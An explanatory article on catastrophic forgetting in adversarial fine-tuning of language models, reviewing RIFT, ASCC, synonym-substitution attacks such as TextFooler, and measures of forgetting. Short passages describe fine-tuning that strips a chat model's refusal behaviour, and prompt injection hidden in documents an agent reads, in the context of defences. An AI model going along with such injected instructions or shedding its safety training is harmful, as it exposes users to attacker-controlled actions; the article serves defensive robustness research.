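# Catastrophic forgetting in adversarial fine-tuning of language models, and regularisers that retain pretrained features

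## What adversarial fine-tuning and catastrophic forgetting are

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on inputs altered to cause mistakes, so that the model resists such inputs later. Catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in the late 1980s, happens when a neural network trains on something new and quickly loses almost everything it learned before. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that adversarial fine-tuning is especially prone to forgetting, and that what the model loses includes features of language that would have helped it withstand attack. Their remedy, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), ties the model during training to a frozen copy of the pretrained one.

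### A film-review classifier built on BERT

Suppose a developer wants a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and builds it on BERT, a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two stages of training. The first, pretraining, needs no human labels and uses 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random, blanks out most of those, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes, so that the model predicts the original pieces better. At the same time, it trains the model to tell whether one stretch of text followed another in the source. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights, which is few by present standards.

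In the next stage, fine-tuning, the developer starts from the pretrained weights, adds a small new output layer, and trains the whole network on labelled reviews. This training can change the pretrained weights as well as the new ones. It also takes little compute. Reproducing any result in the BERT paper took an hour or less on one of Google's specialised chips.

BERT's input always begins with a special marker. At that position, the last layer produces a vector that serves as a summary of the whole input, and the numbers in this vector (768 in the smaller version of BERT) are the features. The new output layer, or classification layer, uses only these features to choose a label, so two reviews with identical features get the same label even if their words differ. In Devlin and colleagues' design, this layer has one weight per feature per label, which makes 1,536 weights for the labels positive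 and negative. Dong and colleagues use a somewhat larger classifier with two layers.

Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector at the marker is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model has been fine-tuned, so retaining pretrained features can't simply mean keeping all 768 numbers unchanged.

### Adversarial examples, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) includes one made from a film review containing the words "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The paper's classifier, an LSTM (an older type of network than BERT), labelled the original review negative with 78% confidence. A search program then replaced "terrible" with "horrific"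 or "horrifying" and a couple of other words with near-synonyms, and the classifier labelled the altered review positive with 59.8% confidence.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put the definition in two conditions. If F is the model, X the original text and X′ the altered one, X′ is an adversarial example when

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε.

The prediction changes while the similarity between the original and altered texts stays at or above a threshold ε that the experimenter sets. The attack program TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure how much the prediction depends on it, then tries synonyms, starting with the most influential word, until the label flips. On a sample of film reviews, TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing an average of 6.1% of the words.

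The first of those percentages is the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model labels correctly. The second is the robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly when an attack can alter them. Papers also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended wrong output. If the attempts cover only reviews that the model originally labelled correctly, TextFooler's rate here is 1 − 13.6/90.9, or about 85%.

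*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness more strictly: a model is robust on an example only if it is right for every allowed combination of substitutions, including the original wording. Robust accuracy in this sense cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same examples. Trying every combination is impossible in practice, since the median review in the paper's data has 10³¹ of them. An attack program tries only a tiny fraction, and a better search might find errors it missed, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

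The figure also depends on which synonyms the rules allow. Dong and colleagues tested an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT on film reviews. Its accuracy was 93.1% on clean text and 38.1% under Alzantot and colleagues' attack, compared with 13.6% for the other BERT under TextFooler. Most of that gap probably comes from the attacks' different search methods and synonym lists, with little due to differences between the two BERT models.

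Replacing randomly chosen words does far less harm than the full attack. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random, BERT's accuracy on a set of one-sentence film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) similarly reports that adversarial examples turned up in 89.9% of the regions examined around BERT's film-review inputs, but that for well-trained models they make up a very small proportion of the possible substitutions, so a developer who tests with random rewordings will find little wrong.

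Researchers disagree about how well the altered texts keep their meaning. Twenty volunteers labelled a hundred of Alzantot and colleagues' altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. But in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two leading synonym attacks and found that the changes often failed to preserve meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. Some of a model's apparent errors under attack may therefore be reasonable responses to sentences whose meaning has changed. Error rates under attack are safer for comparing models under the same attack than for estimating how often a model would fail in use.

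### Two tasks: IMDB and SNLI

Two datasets recur in this research. One is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDB, which has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all strongly favourable or strongly unfavourable. The reviews average 215 words by Jin and colleagues' count, so an attacker has many places to swap a word.

The other task is natural language inference, in which the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are mostly photo captions, and paid workers wrote the hypotheses without seeing the photos. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the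 workers' instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might or might not be true.

Attacks on SNLI usually alter only the hypothesis, which averages about eight words. Dong and colleagues put the average number of allowed combinations at 6.5⁴, or roughly 1,800. That is a small space to search, but changing a single word can change the correct label. In an example from Jin and colleagues' error analysis, the premise mentions a kid running, and changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" in the hypothesis changes the correct label from entailment to neutral. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on this task from 89.4% to 4.0%, and such cases are one reason to treat the 4.0% figure with some care.

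### How networks forget

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the classic demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989, which French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five training trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the ones right.

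People also forget, but less rapidly. In a 1959 experiment that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found rapid forgetting in models of a different memory task. He tried several modifications, including a version with memories learned in advance, but none solved the problem.

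French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the same overlap that lets neural networks generalise to new cases. Each sum, such as "3 + 1 = 4", depends on many weights, and each weight affects many sums. Training on the twos changes these weights to reduce errors on the twos, without taking errors on the ones into account. Even a small change can destroy what the network learned about the ones, because the old solution may sit beside what French calls a weight cliff, where the error rises sharply.

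The same review describes later work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network took to relearn what it seemed to have lost. It often took very little time, so the old knowledge had not gone entirely. Other researchers then found cases where it had, so a failed test alone does not show whether the knowledge is completely gone. The review also covers later work by McRae and Hetherington, who showed that interference disappeared when they first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. The likely reason is that new examples from such a domain resemble old ones, so the network needs to change little to learn them.

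Pretraining on billions of words does not fully protect BERT from forgetting, even though language is a regular domain and such pretraining applies McRae and Hetherington's precaution on a very large scale. Drawing on several earlier studies of fine-tuning, Dong and colleagues describe models that overfit a small set of labelled examples and move away from what they learned in pretraining. If McRae and Hetherington's explanation is right, the protection depends on new examples resembling old ones, and adversarial examples may not resemble them.

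### Losing a task and losing features

For the addition network, forgetting meant failing an old test. The equivalent for BERT would be getting worse at filling in blanks, which wouldn't matter to a developer who wants labels for film reviews. Research on continual learning, where a model learns one task after another, tries to balance performance across old and new tasks. Dong and colleagues are instead concerned with losing features from pretraining that the new task could still use.

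Suppose that pretraining left BERT with nearly the same features for a review that says "terrible" and one that says "horrific". The labelled reviews might contain "terrible" often but "horrific" rarely. Fine-tuning could then reach a low error on those reviews even as the features for the two words drift apart, which would make the classifier easier to fool with a synonym swap. RIFT is meant to prevent this loss of robustness.

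In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction between catastrophic forgetting and what they call concept forgetting. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, on datasets such as satellite photographs, then tested how well its features supported a simple classifier on other sets of images. The features almost always did this less well than before fine-tuning. They use a separate term because the pretraining data of such models is vast and often inaccessible, so they can't measure forgetting the old way, by repeating the original test. They want the model to stay useful for other tasks, whereas Dong and colleagues designed RIFT to get better features for the task at hand, and a model could do well on one of these aims and badly on the other.

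When Dong and colleagues claim that pretraining supplies "robust" features, they mean that adversarial fine-tuning can build a robust classifier from those features, provided it does not destroy them first. Pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning does not produce a robust classifier. The BERT that fell to 38.1% under attack had started from the same pretrained weights as every other BERT.

### Two uses of one phrase

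Adversarial fine-tuning here means that a developer trains a model on adversarially altered inputs to make it robust. Some papers on the safety of chat assistants use the same phrase for nearly the opposite activity, in which an adversary takes a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests and fine-tunes it until it complies.

From here on, "adversarial fine-tuning" means only the defender's robust training. "Harmful fine-tuning" means training that removes a model's safety behaviour, whether or not anyone intends it. Both involve forgetting, which is an unwanted side effect for the defender and the goal of a deliberate attacker.

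### Three kinds of attacker

"Attacker" is an equally loose word. It covers people with very different degrees of control over the process.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What stays with the defender | In the film-review case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses inputs only | The text that goes into the finished model | Training data, training procedure and weights | Someone rewords a hostile review until the classifier labels it positive |
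| Supplies training data | Some or all of the examples used in fine-tuning, and usually the later inputs too | The loss, any constraints on training, the stopping point and the weights | A customer uploads labelled reviews to a company that fine-tunes the model for them |
| Runs the training | Data, loss, constraints, stopping point and the resulting weights | Only what the defender did to the weights before handing them over | Someone downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on their own machine |

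The word-substitution attacks described above all belong in the first row, including those that Dong and colleagues used to test RIFT.

What an attacker knows about a model is separate from what they control. Alzantot and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both assume an attacker who can't inspect the model's design, weights or training data, and can only submit text and read the predictions and their confidence scores. An attacker with a copy of the weights could find the influential words more directly, from the model's gradients. This attacker would still be in the first row as long as the target is the developer's running classifier, but would move to the third by training the copy and using the result.

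## How adversarial fine-tuning works and why it moves a model away from its pretraining

Adversarial fine-tuning differs from ordinary fine-tuning in adding a search before each update of the weights. The training program takes a film review, looks for the allowed rewording on which the current model does worst, and then updates the weights using what it found. In the RIFT paper, Dong and colleagues write the objective as

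min over θ of E [ max over x̂ ∈ B(x) of L(x, x̂, y) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a review, y is its correct label, B(x) is the set of allowed alterations of x, L is the loss (the number that training tries to reduce), and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is an attack on the model, and the outer minimum is the training. Each update changes the model, so the program must search for an alteration again whenever the same review comes up.

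### Searching for the worst rewording

For word substitutions, B(x) comes from a list of substitutes for each word. If "terrible" has two substitutes, "plot" has one, and no other word in a review has any, the review has 3 × 2 = 6 versions, counting the original. Dong and colleagues put the average for an IMDB review at 6¹⁰⁸, or about 10⁸⁴. This is far above Jia and colleagues' median of 10³¹, probably because a few very long reviews dominate the average. An SNLI sentence pair has an average of 6.5⁴ versions, which a program could enumerate, but doing so for the whole corpus would take about a billion evaluations per pass through the data.

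Sampling word substitutions at random takes little compute but misses the hard cases. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, compared random substitutions with their own search method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC). Under Alzantot and colleagues' attack, models trained with ASCC were 46 percentage points more accurate on IMDB and 7.8 points more accurate on SNLI.

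ASCC searches among word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's first layer. No English word lies a tenth of the way from "terrible" to "horrific", but a vector does, and this makes it possible to use gradients, which give the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. If a word has n permitted versions, including itself, with embeddings v₁ to vₙ, ASCC allows any weighted average

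v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, with every w ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

These averages fill the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the smallest convex region that contains all of them. The program takes ten gradient steps, each adjusting the mixing weights for every word in the review at once. This finds a bad case, though not necessarily the worst one.

An attacker can only type real words, not a mixture of 60% "horrific" and 40% "terrible". ASCC therefore penalises evenly spread mixing weights during the search, which pushes each mixture towards a single word. On IMDB, this penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, an attack that replaces the most influential words first. If the penalty is too strong, the search becomes too restricted to find hard cases.

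The shape of the region also matters. The ASCC paper gives these results for an LSTM on IMDB:

| Region around each word | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Alzantot and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 88.5% | 1.0% |
| Ball of fixed radius | 84.6% | 20.1% |
| Smallest box containing every substitute | 76.8% | 64.7% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% |

A ball often fits the substitute words poorly. The box, which comes from Jia and colleagues' certified method, contains every substitute but also a lot of empty space, and training against points in that space lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

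Dong and colleagues also applied ASCC to BERT. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. BERT started almost four points ahead of the LSTM on clean text but finished behind it on both measures. A single comparison can't establish the cause, but the result is what one would expect if adversarial fine-tuning had removed much of the benefit of BERT's pretraining.

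### A loss with two terms

The RIFT paper uses this loss for adversarial fine-tuning:

L = −log q(y | x) + β · KL( q(· | x) ‖ q(· | x̂) ).

Here q(· | x) is the list of probabilities the classifier gives to the possible labels. The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability on the original review. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities p and r, it is the sum of p · log(p/r) over the labels, and it is zero when the two are equal. β sets the weight given to robustness.

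The inner search maximises the same KL divergence, so it looks for the rewording that changes the prediction most, without using the correct label. Searches that use the label can leave traces of it in the altered input, and a classifier can learn to rely on those traces, which is known as label leaking.

Suppose a review is positive, and the model gives (0.9, 0.1) for positive and negative on the original but (0.4, 0.6) on the altered version. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. The divergence is

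0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.73 − 0.18 = 0.55.

Dong and colleagues set β to 10 on IMDB and 5 on SNLI. With β = 10, the robust term is about 5.5, roughly fifty times the cross-entropy, so the update mostly pushes the two predictions to agree.

The model can best reduce the loss by recognising the altered review as positive too. If it gives (0.9, 0.1) on both versions, the loss is only 0.1. But it can also reduce the loss by becoming less confident. Predicting (0.6, 0.4) on both versions gives a loss of 0.51, and predicting (0.5, 0.5) for every review gives 0.69, still far below the initial 5.6. A model whose features don't let it classify both versions confidently can therefore reduce its loss by becoming less confident, but it loses some clean accuracy as a result.

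Both predictions in the KL term come from the model being trained. The pretrained model supplies the starting weights but does not appear in the loss. Recent methods for chat models often add something to compensate. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes a min-max objective for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to produce harmful answers. The objective includes a separate "utility loss" on ordinary questions and answers, so that the model keeps its general abilities while it learns to refuse.

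*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a frozen reference model to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. During training, the main model gets the text with the injection, while the reference model gets the same text without it to estimate how a secure model would respond. Earlier methods gave both models the injected text, which tied the main model to a reference that the attack had already compromised. Removing the injection from the reference model's input reduced attack success rates by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The resulting 27-billion-weight model showed no noticeable decline on nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics, so adversarial training need not cause measurable forgetting when the training loss includes a suitable reference.

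### Why adversarial fine-tuning might forget more

The 2021 loss had no such reference. Dong and colleagues argue that this absence matters more in adversarial fine-tuning than in ordinary fine-tuning, for two reasons.

Adversarial fine-tuning may cause more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, which contain little that resembles a review with dozens of words swapped for near-synonyms. ASCC trains on mixtures of embeddings, which are not text at all. The weights have to move further from their pretrained values to handle such inputs. Dong and colleagues add that adversarial fine-tuning often needs several times as many updates as ordinary fine-tuning, which gives the weights more time to drift.

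Forgetting also matters more in adversarial fine-tuning because the lost pretrained features are more useful there. Adversarial training is prone to overfitting, where a model does well on the altered training examples and much worse on new ones. General features from pretraining should help with new examples, and features that change little when the wording changes should help against substitutions in particular.

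The claim about training time is the weakest part of this argument. In the RIFT experiments, both ordinary and adversarial training could run for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and early stopping kept the version with the best robust accuracy. Longer training may well increase forgetting, but these experiments don't separate its effect from the effect of the altered inputs.

### What the distance plots show

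Dong and colleagues support the argument with two plots of the distance between BERT's pretrained weights and its weights after fine-tuning on IMDB. They use the relative L2 distance, which treats all the weights as coordinates of one point and measures how far that point moves. The first plot shows that the distance keeps growing during adversarial fine-tuning, and the second shows that it is larger at the last epoch when β is higher.

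The second plot is more informative. A larger β increases the loss, but the optimiser in these experiments, AdamW, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so a larger loss does not by itself produce much larger steps. The extra distance more likely reflects what the model has to learn to be robust.

Neither plot shows that the model lost useful features. The weights must move for the model to learn anything, and the distance they move combines useful changes with harmful ones. The distance can also be large without any change in the outputs, as when two units within a layer are swapped along with all their connections. Conversely, at French's weight cliffs, a small movement destroys much of what the network has learned. Dong and colleagues call change in the weights an "imperfect proxy" for change in what the model computes. They use this as an argument against regularisers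 that act only on weights, but it also applies to their plots.

### Small perturbations that improve accuracy

If adversarial fine-tuning erases general features, accuracy should fall on clean text, and probably fall further on text from a new source. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, found this with some methods and the reverse with others. They trained BERT on IMDB reviews and tested it on reviews from both IMDB and Yelp. The table's attack success rates are averages over four word-substitution attacks.

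| Training method | Accuracy on IMDB | Accuracy on Yelp | Attack success rate on IMDB | Time for four epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 91.24% | 63.8% | 79 minutes |
| Word substitutions (three methods) | 92.59–92.70% | 89.15–90.04% | 49.2–59.5% | about 1,500–1,600 minutes |
| Embedding changes, loss on the correct label | 93.80% | 92.11% | 66.2% | 158 minutes |
| Embedding changes, loss on the change in prediction | 93.24% | 92.09% | 71.4% | 163 minutes |
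| Back-translation | 93.44% | 91.50% | 41.6% | 211 minutes |

Training with small changes to the embeddings and a loss on the correct label improved accuracy on both datasets. It also reached 86.59% accuracy on a set of shorter film reviews, compared with 85.27% for ordinary training. Altinisik and colleagues attribute such gains to neurons that specialise more in particular parts of speech.

These models gained little or no robustness, however. On IMDB, attacks succeeded slightly more often against them than against the ordinary model. Altinisik and colleagues took only three gradient steps per search and limited the perturbations to a length of 0.003, so the altered inputs probably stayed very close to the originals and required little change in the model. ASCC also searches embeddings, but it lowered BERT's clean accuracy by almost 15 points. The size and shape of the search region matter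 more than whether the search is over embeddings. Fu and Wang give some theoretical support for this by proving, for a simplified linear transformer, an upper bound on error under attack that falls as the radius of the embedding search grows.

The word-substitution methods did improve robustness, and their accuracy losses fit Dong and colleagues' account better. Accuracy fell by less than a point on IMDB but by 1.2 to 2.1 points on Yelp. After training on the shorter reviews, it fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points on similar reviews and by 3.4 to 6.7 points on Yelp. Losing general features would explain why accuracy fell more on unfamiliar text. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to noise because some substitutions change a review's meaning and make its original label wrong. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be right.

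Back-translation rewords reviews by translating them into another language and back. It does this once, before training, without searching for the model's mistakes. Yet on IMDB it gave the lowest attack success rate with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Translated reviews are fluent and probably resemble the pretraining data more closely than reviews with substitutions do, so this result is consistent with the idea that unnatural inputs cause much of the damage. The benefit was much smaller on the shorter reviews, where the attack success rate fell only from 62.0% to 56.5%.

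### Training on the model's own mistakes

A study of image classifiers seems to contradict Dong and colleagues more directly. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, conclude that fine-tuning on adversarial examples "does not lead to catastrophic forgetting". Their goal was machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a model. They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a random tenth of the training images to forget. For each of these, they found a very similar image that the network misclassified, then fine-tuned the network on that image with the network's own wrong label.

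Test accuracy stayed high even when the fine-tuning data contained only these mislabelled images. When the network trained on both the chosen images and their altered versions, its accuracy on new images was 91.7%, compared with 94.3% for a network retrained from scratch without the chosen images.

The labels explain most of the difference from adversarial fine-tuning. If a network sees an altered picture of a cat and predicts "dog", training it on the label "dog" only makes it more confident in that prediction. Adversarial fine-tuning uses the label "cat", which contradicts the prediction and requires a larger change. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran controls that support this reading, using the altered images with a different wrong label, random images at the same distance from the originals with the network's wrong label, and the original images with wrong labels. Accuracy fell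 much further in all these cases, especially when fine-tuning left out the rest of the training data.

The study also measured how much the model forgot a task, not how much it lost pretrained features, because ResNet-18 had no separate pretraining stage. The AMUN result is therefore compatible with Dong and colleagues' argument, and the controls support the part about inputs that conflict with what a model has learned.

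A smaller result in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with it. They trained BERT to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, and retested it on all three. With ordinary training, accuracy on political bias fell from 69.5% to 62.4%. When a tenth of the training examples were adversarial, it fell only from 69.2% to 68.2%. On hate speech, both versions ended at about 70%. The experiment used one model and a small share of adversarial examples, and task accuracy is an indirect measure of features, but the result suggests that adversarial examples do not always make forgetting worse.

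### Training only a small part of the model

Many developers now use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and freezes the rest. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each chosen weight matrix fixed and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to it. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into the network, and BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer.

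Turbal and colleagues suggest that catastrophic forgetting may matter less with LoRA, because the pretrained weights stay fixed and the added matrices start with no knowledge to lose. A developer can also remove the added matrices to recover the original model exactly. But the features the classifier uses depend on both the pretrained weights and the added matrices, so they can still drift.

Their experiments with LoRA gave mixed results. They compared models trained only on a target task with models first trained on a related task. The extra stage made attacks more successful in 100% of the training sequences for one version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), but in only 42% to 75% for three models trained with LoRA. The LoRA models were also the largest in the study, so size could explain some of the difference.

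Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) tested adversarial training with parameter-efficient methods in *Small Data, Big Noise*. Their method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, moves the embeddings a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and trains on the result. They measured how much this step improved accuracy, using a small part of Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank.

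| What training changes | Gain on clean text | Average gain, clean and noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 points | 19.6 points |
| BitFit | 16.0 points | 12.8 points |
| Adapter | 13.3 points | 9.7 points |
| All weights | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that with few examples, training all of a model's weights makes it overfit to the adversarial inputs, and that training fewer weights limits this. That would fit Dong and colleagues' view of overfitting. But LoRA also gained 23.6 points on clean text, so it had probably learned the task poorly without the extra step, and some of the benefit may have little to do with robustness. The noisy tests used replaced, deleted and swapped words, but no attacker searched for the worst case. The embedding method worked less well for tasks where the model writes text. For these, Cohen and colleagues had another language model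 write alternative wordings, then trained on whichever gave the highest loss.

Some researchers limit how far training can move a model even when they use LoRA. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalise growth in the LoRA matrices while training a model to summarise text consistently when its input contains typing errors, deletions, synonyms or paraphrases. The fine-tuned weights differ from the pretrained ones only by LoRA's additions, so keeping these additions small keeps the model close to its pretrained weights. Their full method, which also compares outputs segment by segment, improved robustness to these input changes, remained competitive on unaltered inputs, and transferred better to other datasets than methods that only encourage consistent outputs.

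## How to measure what fine-tuning has erased

Weight distance is the easiest measure of forgetting because it requires only the old and new weights. *RAFT* (2026) uses it to compare a new method of fine-tuning language models for specialist subjects with ordinary fine-tuning on SmolLM3-3B, a small language model. The average relative distance from the original weights was 0.0458 with the new method and 0.0524 with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper treats the smaller distance as evidence of less forgetting, but adds that distance is not the only factor. The better scores of the model trained with the new method on tests of general ability are stronger evidence.

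Weight distance can also misrank models by how much they have forgotten. Mukhoti and colleagues found that CLIP forgot less with their feature-based regulariser, LDIFS, than with a penalty on weight distance, even though LDIFS left the weights further from their pretrained values. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models under many settings and found that neither the size of the weight change nor the share of weights that changed consistently tracked forgetting.

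### Change in the model's outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions, averaged over inputs from the new task, predicts forgetting better. They first tested this on a small image network trained to classify both handwritten digits and clothing. They fine-tuned the network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For language models with three billion weights, the figure was 71%.

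*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks. Divergence is still an attractive measure because it needs no data from the old tasks, but it shows only how much the predictions have changed, not which abilities the model has lost.

Comparing predictions before and after fine-tuning also does not work directly for the film-review classifier, because pretrained BERT gives no probabilities for "positive" and "negative". A developer could instead compare how the pretrained and fine-tuned versions fill in blanks in the reviews.

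### Loss on text like the pretraining data

A more direct test is to reattach BERT's original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned model and measure how well it fills in blanks. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) did this in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, using WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

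"On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT" examines why fine-tuning the larger, 24-layer version of BERT sometimes fails completely. Its main test case is RTE, an entailment task with about 2,500 training examples. The experiment took three failed and three successful runs, replaced the top layers of each fine-tuned model with the pretrained versions, one more layer at a time, and measured language modelling perplexity. Restoring around 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the original language modelling ability. The successful models showed the same pattern, but fine-tuning had raised their perplexity much less.

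The failed models had not learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss from giving both labels equal probability. The gradients had almost vanished in the lower layers but remained large near the output, so training kept changing the top layers without useful effect. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the optimisation failure caused the forgetting, not the other way round. Smaller early steps and longer training made failures much rarer and raised average accuracy on RTE from 50.9% to 67.3%.

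They also see "no clear motivation" for preserving the original blank-filling ability, except perhaps when fine-tuning is an intermediate step before further training. In their experiments, accuracy on new examples did not fall even when training continued until the loss was almost zero, so any harm from forgetting did not show up in clean accuracy.

Dong and colleagues write that language modelling "is not our concern", and their claim is about features that help a classifier withstand attack. A classifier may not need these features for unaltered reviews, because it can label most of those correctly from common words such as "terrible". In their experiments, training BERT to retain pretrained features during adversarial fine-tuning on IMDB raised accuracy by 0.2 points on unaltered reviews and by 2.4 points under Alzantot and colleagues' attack. These results fit their claim, but the evidence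 is indirect because accuracy does not show which features the model kept.

The layer-replacement result is not very reassuring about classifiers either. The lower layers may still hold most of what BERT learned in pretraining, but a classifier uses features from the last layer, in the part of the network that changed most.

### Forgetting in the output layer

A model's loss on old text can rise even when its features have not changed. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting in their experiments to the output embeddings. A language model has one of these vectors for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and uses them to turn its final features into a score for each possible next token.

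One study trained language models on new material, mostly Korean text, and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on older kinds of text, such as English and code. It then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes in that group must have contributed to it. The table shows how much forgetting fell when the study froze the same number of weights in different places. The frozen weights were those with the smallest typical gradients.

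| Model | Weights frozen | Output embeddings | Input embeddings | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 38.7 million | 31.4% | 2.6% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80.6 million | 33.7% | −0.5% | 0.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 48.2 million | 37.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 176.6 million | 31.3% | −1.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 110.0 million | 51.0% | shared with output | 12.3% |

Freezing the output embeddings did not reduce how much these models learned about the new text. A sixth model, Pythia-160M, broke down at the learning rate used for this comparison but showed the same pattern at a lower rate.

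The cause is an interaction between the loss and the optimiser. At each position in the text, training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others. The gradient for the output embedding of token t is

(pₜ − 1)h if t is the correct token, and pₜh if it is not,

where pₜ is the probability the model gives to t and h is the vector of final features. A token that never appears in the new text only ever gets the second kind of gradient. Each one is tiny, but they all push in much the same direction.

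Adam, the standard optimiser, divides the recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant ε. With a constant gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the step is 5/(5 + 1), or 83% of the learning rate. The embeddings of unused tokens therefore move almost as fast as weights with much larger gradients.

To reduce forgetting, Han and colleagues raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone, which cuts the step in this example to about 0.05% of the learning rate. Across seven models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, the change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of forgetting, generally without reducing what the models learned. For Qwen, the rise in loss on old text fell from 0.629 to 0.202 nats. In a separate comparison on Qwen, a penalty on weight distance removed 64.3% of forgetting, against 69.5% for the higher ε, but it also reduced new learning by 15.4%.

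The remedy was less reliable on Pythia-410M, where two of six runs recovered little and learned less. It also has to operate during training. Repairing the output embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss, because the rest of the output layer had already adjusted to the drift.

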